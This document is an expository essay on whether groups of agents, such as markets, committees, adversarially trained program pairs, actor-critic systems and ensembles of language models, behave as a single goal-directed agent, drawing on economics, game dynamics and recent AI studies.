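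The theorem shows what some group of traders could do, not what most groups do. The economist Yves Balasko also objected that it ignores prices near zero, where the traders' preferences restrict demand, though Kirman thought this made little difference to his own argument. Differences between traders can make a market more orderly. If each trader abruptly changes what it buys, but at a different price from the others, total demand may change smoothly. Kirman describes a result by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which sufficiently varied preferences give the market a single, stable equilibrium, even if the traders don't maximize anything, as long as they stay within their budgets.

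Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, notes that data on a whole economy's purchases over time are usually consistent with the choices of a single utility maximizer. This is weak evidence that the economy acts like one. If total income grows quickly enough, people could not have afforded this year's purchases last year, so the data can't show the market reversing its choice. Jerison also points out that a typical economy with more than two goods has no representative consumer, even with a fixed rule for dividing total income at each set of prices.

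### A representative that disagrees with everyone

Even when a market behaves like a single utility maximizer, its apparent preferences can conflict with those of every trader. Kirman describes an example that Michael Jerison constructed in 1984. Two consumers have fixed shares of total income, and their combined purchases match those of a representative agent at all prices. But there are two combinations of prices and total income where the representative agent prefers the first and both consumers prefer the second.

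This disagreement must come from the representative's choices at other prices, not from a direct choice between the two situations. If both consumers prefer what they buy in the second situation, neither could have afforded it in the first, so the representative couldn't have afforded the total either. An observer who inferred the market's "goal" from its purchases and then changed prices to serve that goal could make every trader worse off.

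The size of the conflict varies widely. In the 1984 example, a payment of less than 0.5 per cent of total income would bring the representative into agreement with the consumers. In a later example by Jerison, the price of one good doubles, and the consumers need 56 per cent more total income than the representative to make up for it. But in that example, all the consumers buy more of one good when its price rises, which is very unusual. Jerison shows that large conflicts can't occur over a typical range of prices if income shares are fixed and people buy more of every good as they get richer. They also can't occur if the representative buys goods in the same proportions at every income, as it does in most macroeconomic models.

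The conflict disappears if something continually redistributes income to maximize a single social welfare function, which scores outcomes by the traders' utilities. The representative then has the same preferences as a planner with that function. However, *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison, 2023) proves that a market can have a representative agent even when its distribution of income isn't optimal under any such function. A market can therefore be coherent without pursuing any combination of its traders' goals. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply when the representative violates the Pareto condition.

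### Do Negishi weights amount to a goal?

The best case for treating a market as one agent assumes complete markets, in which traders can buy and sell claims to any good, deliverable on any date and in any circumstances. Under standard conditions, an equilibrium in such a market is Pareto-optimal. If an extra unit of a good never adds more utility than the one before, any Pareto-optimal allocation maximizes a weighted sum of the traders' utilities. The economist Takashi Negishi used this fact in 1960 to study market equilibria. A trader's weight in this sum, called its Negishi weight, is large when an extra euro would add little to its utility, as is usual for a rich trader.

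Suppose the two planners share a fixed stock of 50 passes and 50 units of charging, and the time planner has €80 of their combined €100. Passes then cost €1.48 each and charging costs €0.52 per unit, so the time planner buys 48.6 passes and 15.4 units of charging. A single agent would divide the goods exactly the same way if it gave the time planner's utility a weight of 0.8 and the fuel planner's a weight of 0.2. If the fuel planner had the €80 instead, the weights would be reversed.

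If the planners share all their beliefs and make every trade at the start, these weights never change. The planners can insure each other against future gains and losses, and the market carries out a single plan that maximizes the expected value of one weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The market then has one fixed goal over the outcomes the contracts cover. Each planner expects to gain from the insurance, so they have a reason to set the market up this way. Wentworth and Lorell made a similar connection. They argued that contracts complete a committee's preferences, and gave the argument an alternative title for economists, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences".

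But one can find suitable weights for any Pareto-optimal allocation after the fact, so finding them shows only that the market wasted nothing. To count as a fixed goal, the same weights should also predict what the market will do when something changes. Kirman cites a study in which regulators limit how much traders can borrow to buy shares. The limit affects only some traders, so the representative agent that matched the market before the rule no longer matches it. The weights could also shift when an unexpected trader arrives or someone's goods lose value in a way nobody could insure against.

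The weights also shift in favour of better forecasters when beliefs differ. In the bridge bet, the planners start with equal wealth. If the bridge is open, their wealth ends up in a ratio of 4 to 1, the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that outcome. Critch's robot changes its owners' weights by the same rule. As with the robot, we can still describe the whole plan as pursuing one goal if outcomes include the state of the bridge. But the market has no fixed goal over passes and charging alone.

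A closed group of AI agents with shared beliefs and binding contracts could act like a single agent. A group is much less likely to do so if its agents have different owners, keep encountering new goods and partners, and can't contract for every possibility in advance.

### Markets with coherent beliefs

A market can also be more coherent than its traders if we judge it by whether its prices form consistent probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to design an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because it requires a reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them, including the value of a distant digit of π.

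The algorithm simulates a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The price of a share is the probability the algorithm assigns to the statement. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one. The traders are programs that place orders each day and whose running time grows no faster than some power of the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Garrabrant and colleagues use the term "logical inductor" for a market that no such trader can exploit, and they prove that an algorithm can compute one.

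Suppose two statements can't both be true, and their shares settle at 30 and 40 cents, while a share in "at least one of them is true" settles at 80 cents. Once the process has proved that they can't both be true, a trader can buy the first two shares, sell the third and make 10 cents whatever the truth turns out to be. The trader could repeat this every day, so the market would be exploitable. Other traders could make unlimited profits if a proved statement stayed below $1, or if a price swung between two levels forever. A logical inductor can't be exploited in these ways, so its prices converge to a consistent set of probabilities.

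The traders can be much cruder than the market. The one in this example has to handle only three statements. The algorithm gives each trader a limited budget, which caps the damage a bad trader can do. It also combines their orders into those of one large trader. More traders join each day.

The algorithm then looks for prices at which the large trader can't profit. If we raise the price of every share this trader would buy and lower the price of every share it would sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make money. The algorithm finds prices close enough to these to limit the trader's profit on day *n* to 2^(−*n*) dollars, which adds up to less than $1 over all days.

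This works only if the traders' orders change continuously with prices. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader bought shares in it at any price below 50 cents and sold them at 50 cents or more, no price would balance the market. A trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

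The market's coherence therefore depends on an algorithm that works out how traders will respond before it sets prices, which ordinary markets don't have. Garrabrant and colleagues also stress that their guarantees apply only in the long run, so the algorithm's prices on any given day may still contradict each other. Their bounds on how long the prices take to become coherent are poor, and they call the algorithm impractical.

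Even consistent prices wouldn't give the market a goal, because probabilities don't determine which outcomes are better. The earlier trip benefits the time planner if a bridge is open and the fuel planner if it is closed. If the market price implies a 0.7 probability that the bridge is open, the time planner expects to gain 0.1 from the trip and the fuel planner expects to lose 1.1, so the time planner would go and the fuel planner would stay at the depot. A developer could build a coherent agent by combining the market's prices with either planner's utility function, but the agent's goal would come from that planner.

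## The mathematics of two systems trained against each other

Two traders can both gain from a deal, but two opponents in a zero-sum game can't. Developers still build such pairs on purpose.

Suppose the delivery firm is worried about robbery and trains two programs against each other. The dispatcher sends a van by the motorway or the town route, and the thief waits on one of the two roads. The thief wins if they choose the same road. The dispatcher chooses the motorway with probability 1/2 + *x*, and the thief with probability 1/2 + *y*, so they meet with probability

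(1/2 + *x*)(1/2 + *y*) + (1/2 − *x*)(1/2 − *y*) = 1/2 + 2*xy*

Ignoring constants, the dispatcher chooses *x* to lower *xy*, and the thief chooses *y* to raise it. The game has one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. It is at *x* = *y* = 0, where both programs use each road half the time.

### Why the pair circles

Gradient training changes each program's number in the direction that increases its payoff, at a rate equal to the payoff's slope. The dispatcher is trained to lower *xy*, whose slope in the *x* direction is *y*, so *x* changes at rate −*y*. The thief is trained to raise *xy*, whose slope in the *y* direction is *x*, so *y* changes at rate *x*. If the dispatcher starts by favouring the motorway, the thief moves towards the motorway, the dispatcher shifts to the town route, the thief follows it there, and the dispatcher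 returns to the motorway.

The squared distance from the origin, *x*² + *y*², changes at rate 2*x*(−*y*) + 2*y*(*x*) = 0, so the pair circles the equilibrium forever at a constant distance. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) uses this game as its smallest example of the problem.

No function of *x* and *y* can rise all the way round the circle, because it would need two different values at the starting point. For the same reason, no set of scores for the routes could match the planners' Condorcet cycle.

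We can also see from the derivatives that the pair isn't following the gradient of any function. If it were following the gradient of a function *f*, the slopes of *f* would be −*y* in the *x* direction and *x* in the *y* direction. Differentiating the first with respect to *y* gives −1, and differentiating the second with respect to *x* gives 1. For a smooth function these two results must be equal, so the matrix of derivatives must be symmetric. Here its rows are (0, −1) and (1, 0), so it is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping rows and columns reverses every sign.

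The derivative test proves less than the circle does, because a system can climb a function without taking the steepest path. Suppose each program also incurs a small penalty for straying from an even split, so that *x* changes at rate −*y* − 0.1*x* and *y* at rate *x* − 0.1*y*. The matrix still isn't symmetric, but the pair now spirals into the origin, and its distance from the origin steadily decreases.

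Actual training moves in steps. With steps of size 0.1, *x* becomes *x* − 0.1*y* and *y* becomes *y* + 0.1*x*. The new squared distance is

(*x* − 0.1*y*)² + (*y* + 0.1*x*)² = 1.01(*x*² + *y*²)

so it grows by 1 per cent at every step and doubles about every 70 steps. If the dispatcher starts by using the motorway 80 per cent of the time and the thief starts with an even split, a little over a hundred steps will bring one of them to using a single road.

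Strictly speaking, the pair now does increase a function, its squared distance from equilibrium. But neither program is trained to increase that distance, and it stops rising if they take turns. If the thief always responds to the dispatcher's latest move, *x*² + *y*² − 0.1*xy* stays exactly constant and the pair keeps to a closed curve.

### Games with a common function

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential games in 1996. In the simplest kind, whenever one player changes its move, a shared function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. If all the players follow their own gradients, the group follows the gradient of the potential.

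John and David's choice between keeping and waiving their vetoes is a potential game. Each gains 0.5 by keeping his veto, whatever the other does, so the potential is 0.5 times the number of vetoes kept. It is highest when both keep their vetoes, although both men would prefer that both waive them. The members of a group can therefore all act to increase the same function and reach an outcome that is worse for each of them than another they could have chosen together.

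*Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) gives a test for whether a game has a potential. Sandholm splits a game into component games according to whose choices affect the payoffs, and proves that the game has a potential exactly when all the active players in each component game have identical payoffs. John and David pass the test because their choices affect their payoffs separately, so no component game has two active players whose payoffs could differ. The dispatcher and the thief fail it because their payoffs from the joint term, 2*xy*, are exactly opposite.

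Two players with opposed goals can still descend a single function together. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of one player that chooses *x* to minimize *x*² + *y*² and another that chooses *y* to maximize it. The game is zero-sum, but each player's best direction depends only on its own number, so together they descend *x*² − *y*². The pair circles in the *xy* game because each player's best direction there depends on the other's number.

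Most games lie between these extremes. Candogan and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, show that any finite game is the sum of three parts:

- a potential part
- a harmonic part, which produces the cycling
- a nonstrategic part, made up of payoffs that a player's own choice can't affect.

At every outcome of a harmonic game, the players' gains and losses from switching individually add up to zero. If the thief has just caught the van, for example, the dispatcher would gain 1 by switching roads and the thief would lose 1. The nonstrategic part doesn't affect anyone's choices, but it can greatly affect their welfare. John and David each lose 1 when the other keeps his veto. These losses belong to the nonstrategic part, so the potential doesn't include them.

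*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses this decomposition to score games from 0 (harmonic) to 1 (potential) and uses the score to predict whether learning will converge.

Balduzzi and colleagues make a similar split for players with continuous parameters, such as neural networks. At each point, they divide the matrix of derivatives into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the game has a potential. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, the players conserve a quantity that works like energy in physics. In the *xy* game, that quantity is half the squared distance from the origin.

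Even players with a potential may fail to follow it if they take large steps. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) study large populations of drivers who learn which road to take. Suppose there are two identical roads, and the delay on each is proportional to the *p*th power of its traffic. Average delay is lowest when the drivers split evenly. If they react too strongly to delays, they can all keep switching together from one road to the other, which makes the average delay 2^*p* times as long, or four times as long when delay grows with the square of traffic.

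### Cycling in zero-sum learning

Instead of taking gradient steps, many learning algorithms keep a running total of the payoff each option would have given so far, and choose options with higher totals more often. A penalty called a regularizer stops them from always choosing the option with the highest total. These algorithms have no regret, which means that over time their average payoff is at least as good as the best single option would have given against the same opponents.

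Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that when regularized learners play a zero-sum game in continuous time, and the game has an equilibrium that uses every option, almost every path of their strategies returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different regularizers, and it also holds for networks of players who each play zero-sum games against their neighbours.

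The proof tracks the differences between the running totals. A set of possible starting points changes shape as it moves but keeps its volume, so the points can't all converge on one. A conserved quantity also keeps them from drifting away. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, interpret this quantity as the players' total distance from equilibrium. Because the flow preserves volume and stays in a confined space, it has to keep returning near where it started.

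If no equilibrium uses every option, the players gradually abandon the options that no equilibrium uses and keep shifting among the rest. They can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no randomizing. When the learners update in discrete steps, they can move away from equilibrium instead of cycling around it. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves that in one class of harmonic games the standard algorithms move away at a geometric rate, as the dispatcher and the thief do.

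### The impossibility theorem

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no rule for updating strategies leads players to equilibrium in every game, under a demanding definition of convergence. The theorem covers rules that determine the players' next strategies from their current ones, continuously and without randomness, and that never move players who are already at an equilibrium. Such a rule converges if some continuous function decreases along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of them. Milionis and colleagues give a game with two players and three options each for which no rule meets this definition.

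In their game, the equilibria form a closed loop. If a rule converged, running it for long enough would bring every combination of strategies into a thin tube around the loop. The full space of strategies has no holes, so one can shrink the loop to a point within it. The rule never moves an equilibrium, so it would leave the loop in place while carrying every stage of this shrinking into the tube. One could then shrink the loop to a point without leaving the tube, which is impossible because the loop goes around the hole in the tube's middle.

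The theorem doesn't explain the dispatcher and the thief, whose game has a single equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games the equilibria never form a loop, and several rules do converge. The game in the proof is also degenerate, meaning that it depends on exact numerical ties that almost any small change to the payoffs would remove. But an earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), shows that for a range of nearby games, including ones without such ties, no rule converges even to approximate equilibria, where each player could gain up to about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 by changing strategy. That result assumes that the rule also leaves players where they are at every approximate equilibrium.

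*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that convergent rules exist for every non-degenerate game. The simplest picks an equilibrium and moves straight toward it. But this requires finding the equilibrium first, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method can do this for games in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that always converges has steps that are similarly hard to compute. The theorem also doesn't apply to random rules, since players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually land near an equilibrium, though it may take exponentially long.

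The mathematics behind the theorem also helps clarify what it means for a pair to optimize something. Charles Conley proved in 1978 that every deterministic system of this kind has a function that falls as the system moves, except among states it can return to with arbitrarily small nudges. The circling pair can return to every state, so its function never changes. In other systems, the function may fall for a while before the system starts to cycle. We therefore learn little about a composite from the fact that some function falls as it moves, just as we learn little about an agent from the fact that some utility function fits its behaviour.

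### What a cycling pair can still do

A pair without a common objective may still do what its designer wants. Over time, the dispatcher's average strategy approaches an even split. If the pair starts at *x* = 0.3, *y* = 0 and circles, the average *x* up to time *T* is 0.3 sin(*T*)/*T*, which shrinks towards zero. The firm could use this average by picking a random moment from the dispatcher's training and choosing a road with the probabilities the dispatcher used at that moment.

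In any two-player zero-sum game, if neither side's average regret exceeds *ε*, then when both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2*ε* by switching to another strategy. This is because the payoffs cancel out, so the two sides' largest possible gains add up to the sum of their average regrets.

The guarantee is much weaker in other games. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) restate a well-known result that average play under no-regret learning approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player could gain by committing to one option in every round. But Piliouras and colleagues construct no-regret learners that approach such an equilibrium while playing only strictly dominated options, which are worse than a particular alternative whatever the other players do.

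Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, consist of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates the probability *D* that an image is real. Training rewards the discriminator for telling real images from generated ones and the generator for fooling it. If an image makes up a share *p* of the real images and *q* of the generated ones, the discriminator maximizes *p* log *D* + *q* log(1 − *D*), which is highest at *D* = *p*/(*p* + *q*). At equilibrium, *q* equals *p* for every image, so the discriminator can only guess. The generator has then learned to produce realistic images in the right proportions, a goal the designer built into the game even though training never rewarded either network for it directly.

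However, the networks may never reach that point, and it is hard to tell how close they are. Letcher and colleagues note that neither network's loss is a useful guide to image quality. A generator's loss can rise because its images have become worse or because the discriminator has improved. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) also finds cycles in a large class of zero-sum games whose payoffs are more complicated than *xy* and closer to those of neural networks.

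### Rules that stop the cycling

Over a full circle, the thief catches the van half the time on average, the same as at equilibrium, so neither the dispatcher nor the thief would gain by settling there. The firm has a reason to want them to settle, because real thieves may not behave like the one in training. If the firm deploys the dispatcher when it uses the motorway 80 per cent of the time, a thief who notices can catch 80 per cent of the vans.

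Several small changes to the training rule make the pair converge. An extragradient rule first takes a trial step, then goes back and takes the real step using the slopes it found there. An optimistic rule predicts the next slope from the last two: it doubles the current slope and subtracts the previous one. Balduzzi and colleagues propose a rule they call symplectic gradient adjustment, which adds a second push to each step. In the *xy* game this push points straight at the origin. With steps of 0.1, the rules compare as follows:

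| Rule | Squared distance from equilibrium after each step |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | × 1.01 |
| Extragradient | × 0.9901 |
| Optimistic | × 0.99 (approximately, in the long run) |
| Symplectic adjustment, both pushes weighted equally | × 0.82 |

The symplectic adjustment requires information about how each side's slope depends on the other's parameters, so it suits a developer who trains both. An optimistic learner needs only its own recent slopes. Using the optimistic rule also serves the learner's own objective, since Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite work in which rules of this kind reduce regret much faster in two-player zero-sum games.

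These rules also work in games other than *xy*. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the game, optimistic and extragradient learners with small enough steps converge to an equilibrium in harmonic games with any number of players. Their distance from it shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, which depends on the square of the step size, as in the table.

Players take longer to converge when they see less. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on players who observe only their own loss in each round. Getting ten times closer to equilibrium takes about 100 times as many rounds for their average play, but at least 1,000 times as many for their current play. Hait and colleagues show that current play can converge as fast as average play if the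 players also see each other's actions.

Letcher and colleagues tested the symplectic adjustment on small generative adversarial networks. When the data formed 16 clusters, plain gradient training failed completely, while the adjusted rule converged quickly. In another test, the data formed a single cloud in 75 dimensions. A standard training method learned the cloud's spread in only one direction, while the adjusted rule learned it in nearly all directions. Both datasets were artificial, so the results show that the rule can fix these failures but not how much it would help a large image generator.

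### Does convergence give the pair a goal?

Once the pair spirals inwards, its distance from equilibrium is a function that improves as it moves. But this function doesn't work as a goal if we change the game. Suppose vans on the motorway start carrying three times as much cargo, so that the thief gains 3 by catching one there and 1 in town. At the new equilibrium, both programs choose the motorway a quarter of the time. If the pair's goal had been an even split, it would have stayed where it was. Saying that its goal is to reach whatever the equilibrium happens to be only restates that there are two programs with opposed goals.

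An equilibrium also reveals very little about the players' goals. The even split would still be an equilibrium if the dispatcher and the thief swapped goals, or if both wanted to meet. Piliouras and colleagues prove that if each of *N* players has *m* options, with *m* at least three, an equilibrium that uses every option is generally also an equilibrium of at least 2^(*Nm*) strategically different games. With two players and three options each, that is at least 64 games.

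The pair comes closer to having a goal if one side learns much faster than the other. Suppose the thief always finds its best reply before the dispatcher moves again. In the original game, the thief then catches the van with probability 1/2 + |*x*|. This is a fixed function of the dispatcher's own choices, and the dispatcher descends it until it reaches an even split. In the game with the more valuable motorway cargo, the dispatcher's expected loss is the larger of 3*p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is its probability of choosing the motorway. This loss is lowest at *p* = 1/4. What the pair does in both games can therefore be predicted from a single goal, to minimize the worst expected loss. This is the dispatcher's own goal, pursued on the assumption that the thief will always make its best reply.

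## Simulations and experiments with components that vote

When the thief was fast, a single goal predicted the pair's behavior both before and after the cargo changed. Jørgensen and colleagues turn this kind of check into a formal test of whether a group counts as one agent.

### A test for collective agency

The test compares two causal models of the same group. The detailed model lists every component and how each one chooses its policy in response to everything else. The simple model replaces the components with a single chooser, which always adopts the policy with the highest expected value of some utility function. A translation maps changes to the real group or its surroundings, such as roadworks on the motorway, to changes in the simple model. The group passes if the two models give the same probabilities for the outcomes, both when nothing changes and after every change the translation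 covers.

The delivery firm shows why predicting behaviour when nothing changes isn't enough. Suppose the planners always vote on the coast road last, so the vans take it every morning. An observer who models the firm as one agent whose favourite is the coast road predicts every trip correctly. When the motorway closes, the planners vote only between the town route and the coast road, and the town route wins. A single agent wouldn't give up its favourite road because a road it never used had closed, so the firm fails the test.

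Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if each component keeps the same policy whatever changes elsewhere, because the group's own policy then never changes either. A network with frozen weights has a fixed policy in this sense, even though it reacts to its inputs. If the change elsewhere had come before training, the network might have learned a different policy.

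The proof requires the simple model to keep every distinction in the information that affects the group's choice. Suppose a fixed program takes the motorway in rain and the town route on ice, but the simple model records both as "bad weather". In autumn, when bad weather is mostly rain, the program seems to choose the motorway in bad weather. In winter, when it is mostly ice, the program seems to choose the town route, so it appears to have adapted to the season although its policy never changed. The proof also requires that some change to the real group could produce each setting of the simple model.

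Components that share a goal can fail the test too. In one example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. But if each agent only makes its best reply to the other, they can also settle on 0, because neither gains by switching alone. They pass the test if each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Whether a group counts as one agent therefore depends on how its members reason about each other as well as on what they want.

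### A pair that pursues what neither part wants

A system can also be more coherent than its components. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Training rewards the critic only for accurate predictions and the actor only for picking actions the critic rates highly.

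Suppose the firm's reward is 1 for a delivery on time and 0 for a late one. A van arrives on time 90 per cent of the time if the road is clear and 30 per cent of the time if it is jammed. The motorway is clear half the time and the town route 80 per cent of the time. An accurate critic predicts 0.6 for the motorway and 0.78 for the town route, so the actor picks the town route. If roadworks leave the town route clear only 30 per cent of the time, the critic lowers its prediction for that route to 0.48 and the actor switches to the motorway.

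The critic succeeds if it predicts deliveries correctly, even if every one is late, and the actor succeeds if the predictions are high, even if they are wrong. Yet together they always take the route with the best chance of an on-time delivery. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that when such a pair makes one choice at a time, it can be modeled exactly as a single agent maximizing the reward.

This solves a puzzle about incentives. Under an earlier method for finding incentives from a causal diagram, neither the actor nor the critic appears to have a reason to influence the state of the world (here, the traffic), but a single agent that wants on-time deliveries does have a reason to clear the road. A safety check that looks at each component separately could therefore miss an incentive that the two have together.

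The proof assumes the critic is right about every action, including actions the actor never takes. If a real critic mistakenly predicted 0.85 for the motorway, the actor would choose it and the pair would no longer maximize the reward. The simple model also has no critic, so it can't predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic's predictions.

### Countries that vote on pollution

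Jørgensen and colleagues applied their framework to a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on its own level of pollution, *q*. Each citizen has the utility function

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *Q* is the total pollution of all five countries, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ between citizens. A citizen therefore wants some local pollution but dislikes the world total. The simulation lowers *a* by a different amount for each citizen, as a tax or a campaign might, and then finds the levels at which no citizen could gain by voting differently.

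The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learned to translate the 1,000 changes to citizens into one change per country. It trained on 1,000 sets of changes, and Jørgensen and colleagues tested it on another 500. They compared its predictions with a baseline that ignores the changes and always predicts the original pollution levels:

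| Voting rule | Change in error from baseline | Average error, baseline | Average error, one-agent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | −95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | −88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | +9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their utility functions, and a system of payments removes any incentive to lie. The country then picks the level with the highest total utility. The sum of functions of the form above has the same form, so each country is exactly the kind of agent that the simple model assumes. The small remaining error comes from the neural network's imperfect learning. This result is a test of the method, since we already know from the algebra that these countries are agents.

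The result for median voting is more informative, because no such formula exists. But median voting suits the one-agent model well. The citizens' preferences are single-peaked, so majorities can't cycle, and the median citizen's utility function has the form the model assumes. If the same citizen were always the median, the country would behave exactly like that citizen. But the changes affect citizens differently, so a different citizen may become the median, which probably explains some of the extra error.

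Neither of the two successful rules could have produced a cycle here. A harder test would have each country vote on two issues at once, such as pollution and taxes, because a chain of majority votes can then reach almost any outcome.

Under the third rule, each country picks one citizen at random and adopts that citizen's utility function. After any single draw, the country is a perfect utility maximizer, but over many draws it has no fixed goal, like the firm that picks a planner at random each morning. The baseline's error is almost four times as high as it is under the other rules, which suggests that the lottery matters much more than the changes to citizens' preferences. No model that makes a single prediction can remove the error caused by the lottery.

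The rise of 9.3 per cent, however, suggests a problem with the fitting, because the one-agent model could have matched the baseline by ignoring the changes and predicting the same levels every time. The network probably learned chance patterns from the random draws in its 1,000 training examples. Jørgensen and colleagues also had to set one parameter by hand, the strength of each country's response to world pollution, because the random draws would have biased the regression they used for the other rules. They used the average over the country's citizens. Their definition of collective agency compares the probabilities of outcomes, whereas this simulation scored single predictions. A model that predicted a spread of outcomes might do better, but it would have to let each country's utility function vary at random.

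### Averaging repeated answers

Experiments with language models mostly measure coherence by consistency over repeated runs. To calculate error-incoherence for a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variance and divide it by the total error:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ (bias² + variance)

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included two multiple-choice exams, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU, as well as SWE-bench, in which models fix faults in real software. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer. When they split a model's answers to a single question at the median length, the longer half also had much higher error-incoherence, although its accuracy was similar.

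In the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues then tested whether an ensemble would be more consistent than a single run. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. Each answer gave a probability for every option, and they averaged these probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers. They compared ten groups that shared no answers to see how much the averages varied. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same.

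If a single answer has bias *B* and variance *V*, a group of *E* answers therefore has an error-incoherence of

(*V*/*E*) / (*B*² + *V*/*E*) = *V* / (*V* + *EB*²)

If half of a model's error comes from variance, averaging 32 answers reduces variance to 1/33 of the remaining error, or about 3 per cent. The total error almost halves, and nearly all that remains is a consistent mistake that more averaging won't fix.

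This method works when someone can collect the answers before acting on any of them. Hägele and colleagues point out that it is impractical for an agent acting in the world, which usually can't undo one attempt to make another. The ensemble also consisted of one model's answers to the same question, which varied around a single average, while components with different goals have no shared target to vary around.

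### More consistent votes, more cycles

An ensemble that averages probabilities gives each option a number, so its ranking of the options can't contain a cycle. When an ensemble instead votes on two options at a time, without such numbers, its votes can become more consistent from run to run while contradicting each other more often.

Suppose the firm fills a committee by random draws, with each draw equally likely to add a time planner, a fuel planner or an accident planner. The committee votes on all three pairs of routes, and the next day the firm draws a new one. The chances are:

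| Planners on the committee | Majority prefers motorway to town route | Majorities form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0% |
| 3 | 74% | 22% |
| 9 | 86% | 57% |
| 31 | 97% | 92% |

When the firm draws a single planner each day, that planner's ranking is transitive, but the votes vary from day to day with the planner drawn. A committee of 31 votes the same way on almost every day because the random differences between draws average out, but its votes form a cycle on most days because the planners' goals still conflict. The committee avoids a cycle only if planners of one kind hold more than half the seats, which becomes less likely as the committee grows.

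Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, treat avoiding cycles and giving the same answers across runs as independent kinds of consistency. One of their hypothetical methods shuffles the options at random and reports every comparison according to the shuffled order, so its answers never form a cycle but change at random from run to run. Another gives the same answers on every run, but those answers contain cycles.

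To measure cycles, they use the coefficient of consistency, which Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced for human judges:

*ζ* = 1 − (number of cyclic trios) / (largest possible number of cyclic trios)

A perfectly transitive judge scores 1, while one that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all trios and score close to 0 on a long list. Pokharel and colleagues measure variation between runs with Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance and −1 if one reverses the other.

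They applied both measures to three language models that ranked homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen produced the most stable rankings. DeepSeek often came between them on both measures. A hospital's choice of model would therefore depend on which measure it used. These tests looked at individual models, but the same measures could describe a panel.

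When Pokharel and colleagues simulated a judge with a single ranking and random noise, *ζ* and *τ* both rose as the list got longer. With real cases, *τ* kept rising but *ζ* levelled off. The ranking of a long list can therefore be stable even when the judgments behind it contain cycles at as high a rate as those for shorter lists.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Averaging also helps less when models make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators gave. On 1,000 items from the MNLI dataset, the models' majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model, Qwen3-32B.

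Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have scored about 94 per cent. To get this figure, he measured how often each model confused one answer with another, separately for items with low, moderate and high annotator disagreement. He then simulated votes in which each model made these mistakes at the measured rates, independently of the others. Differences in difficulty between the three groups of items explained only 6.8 per cent of the gap.

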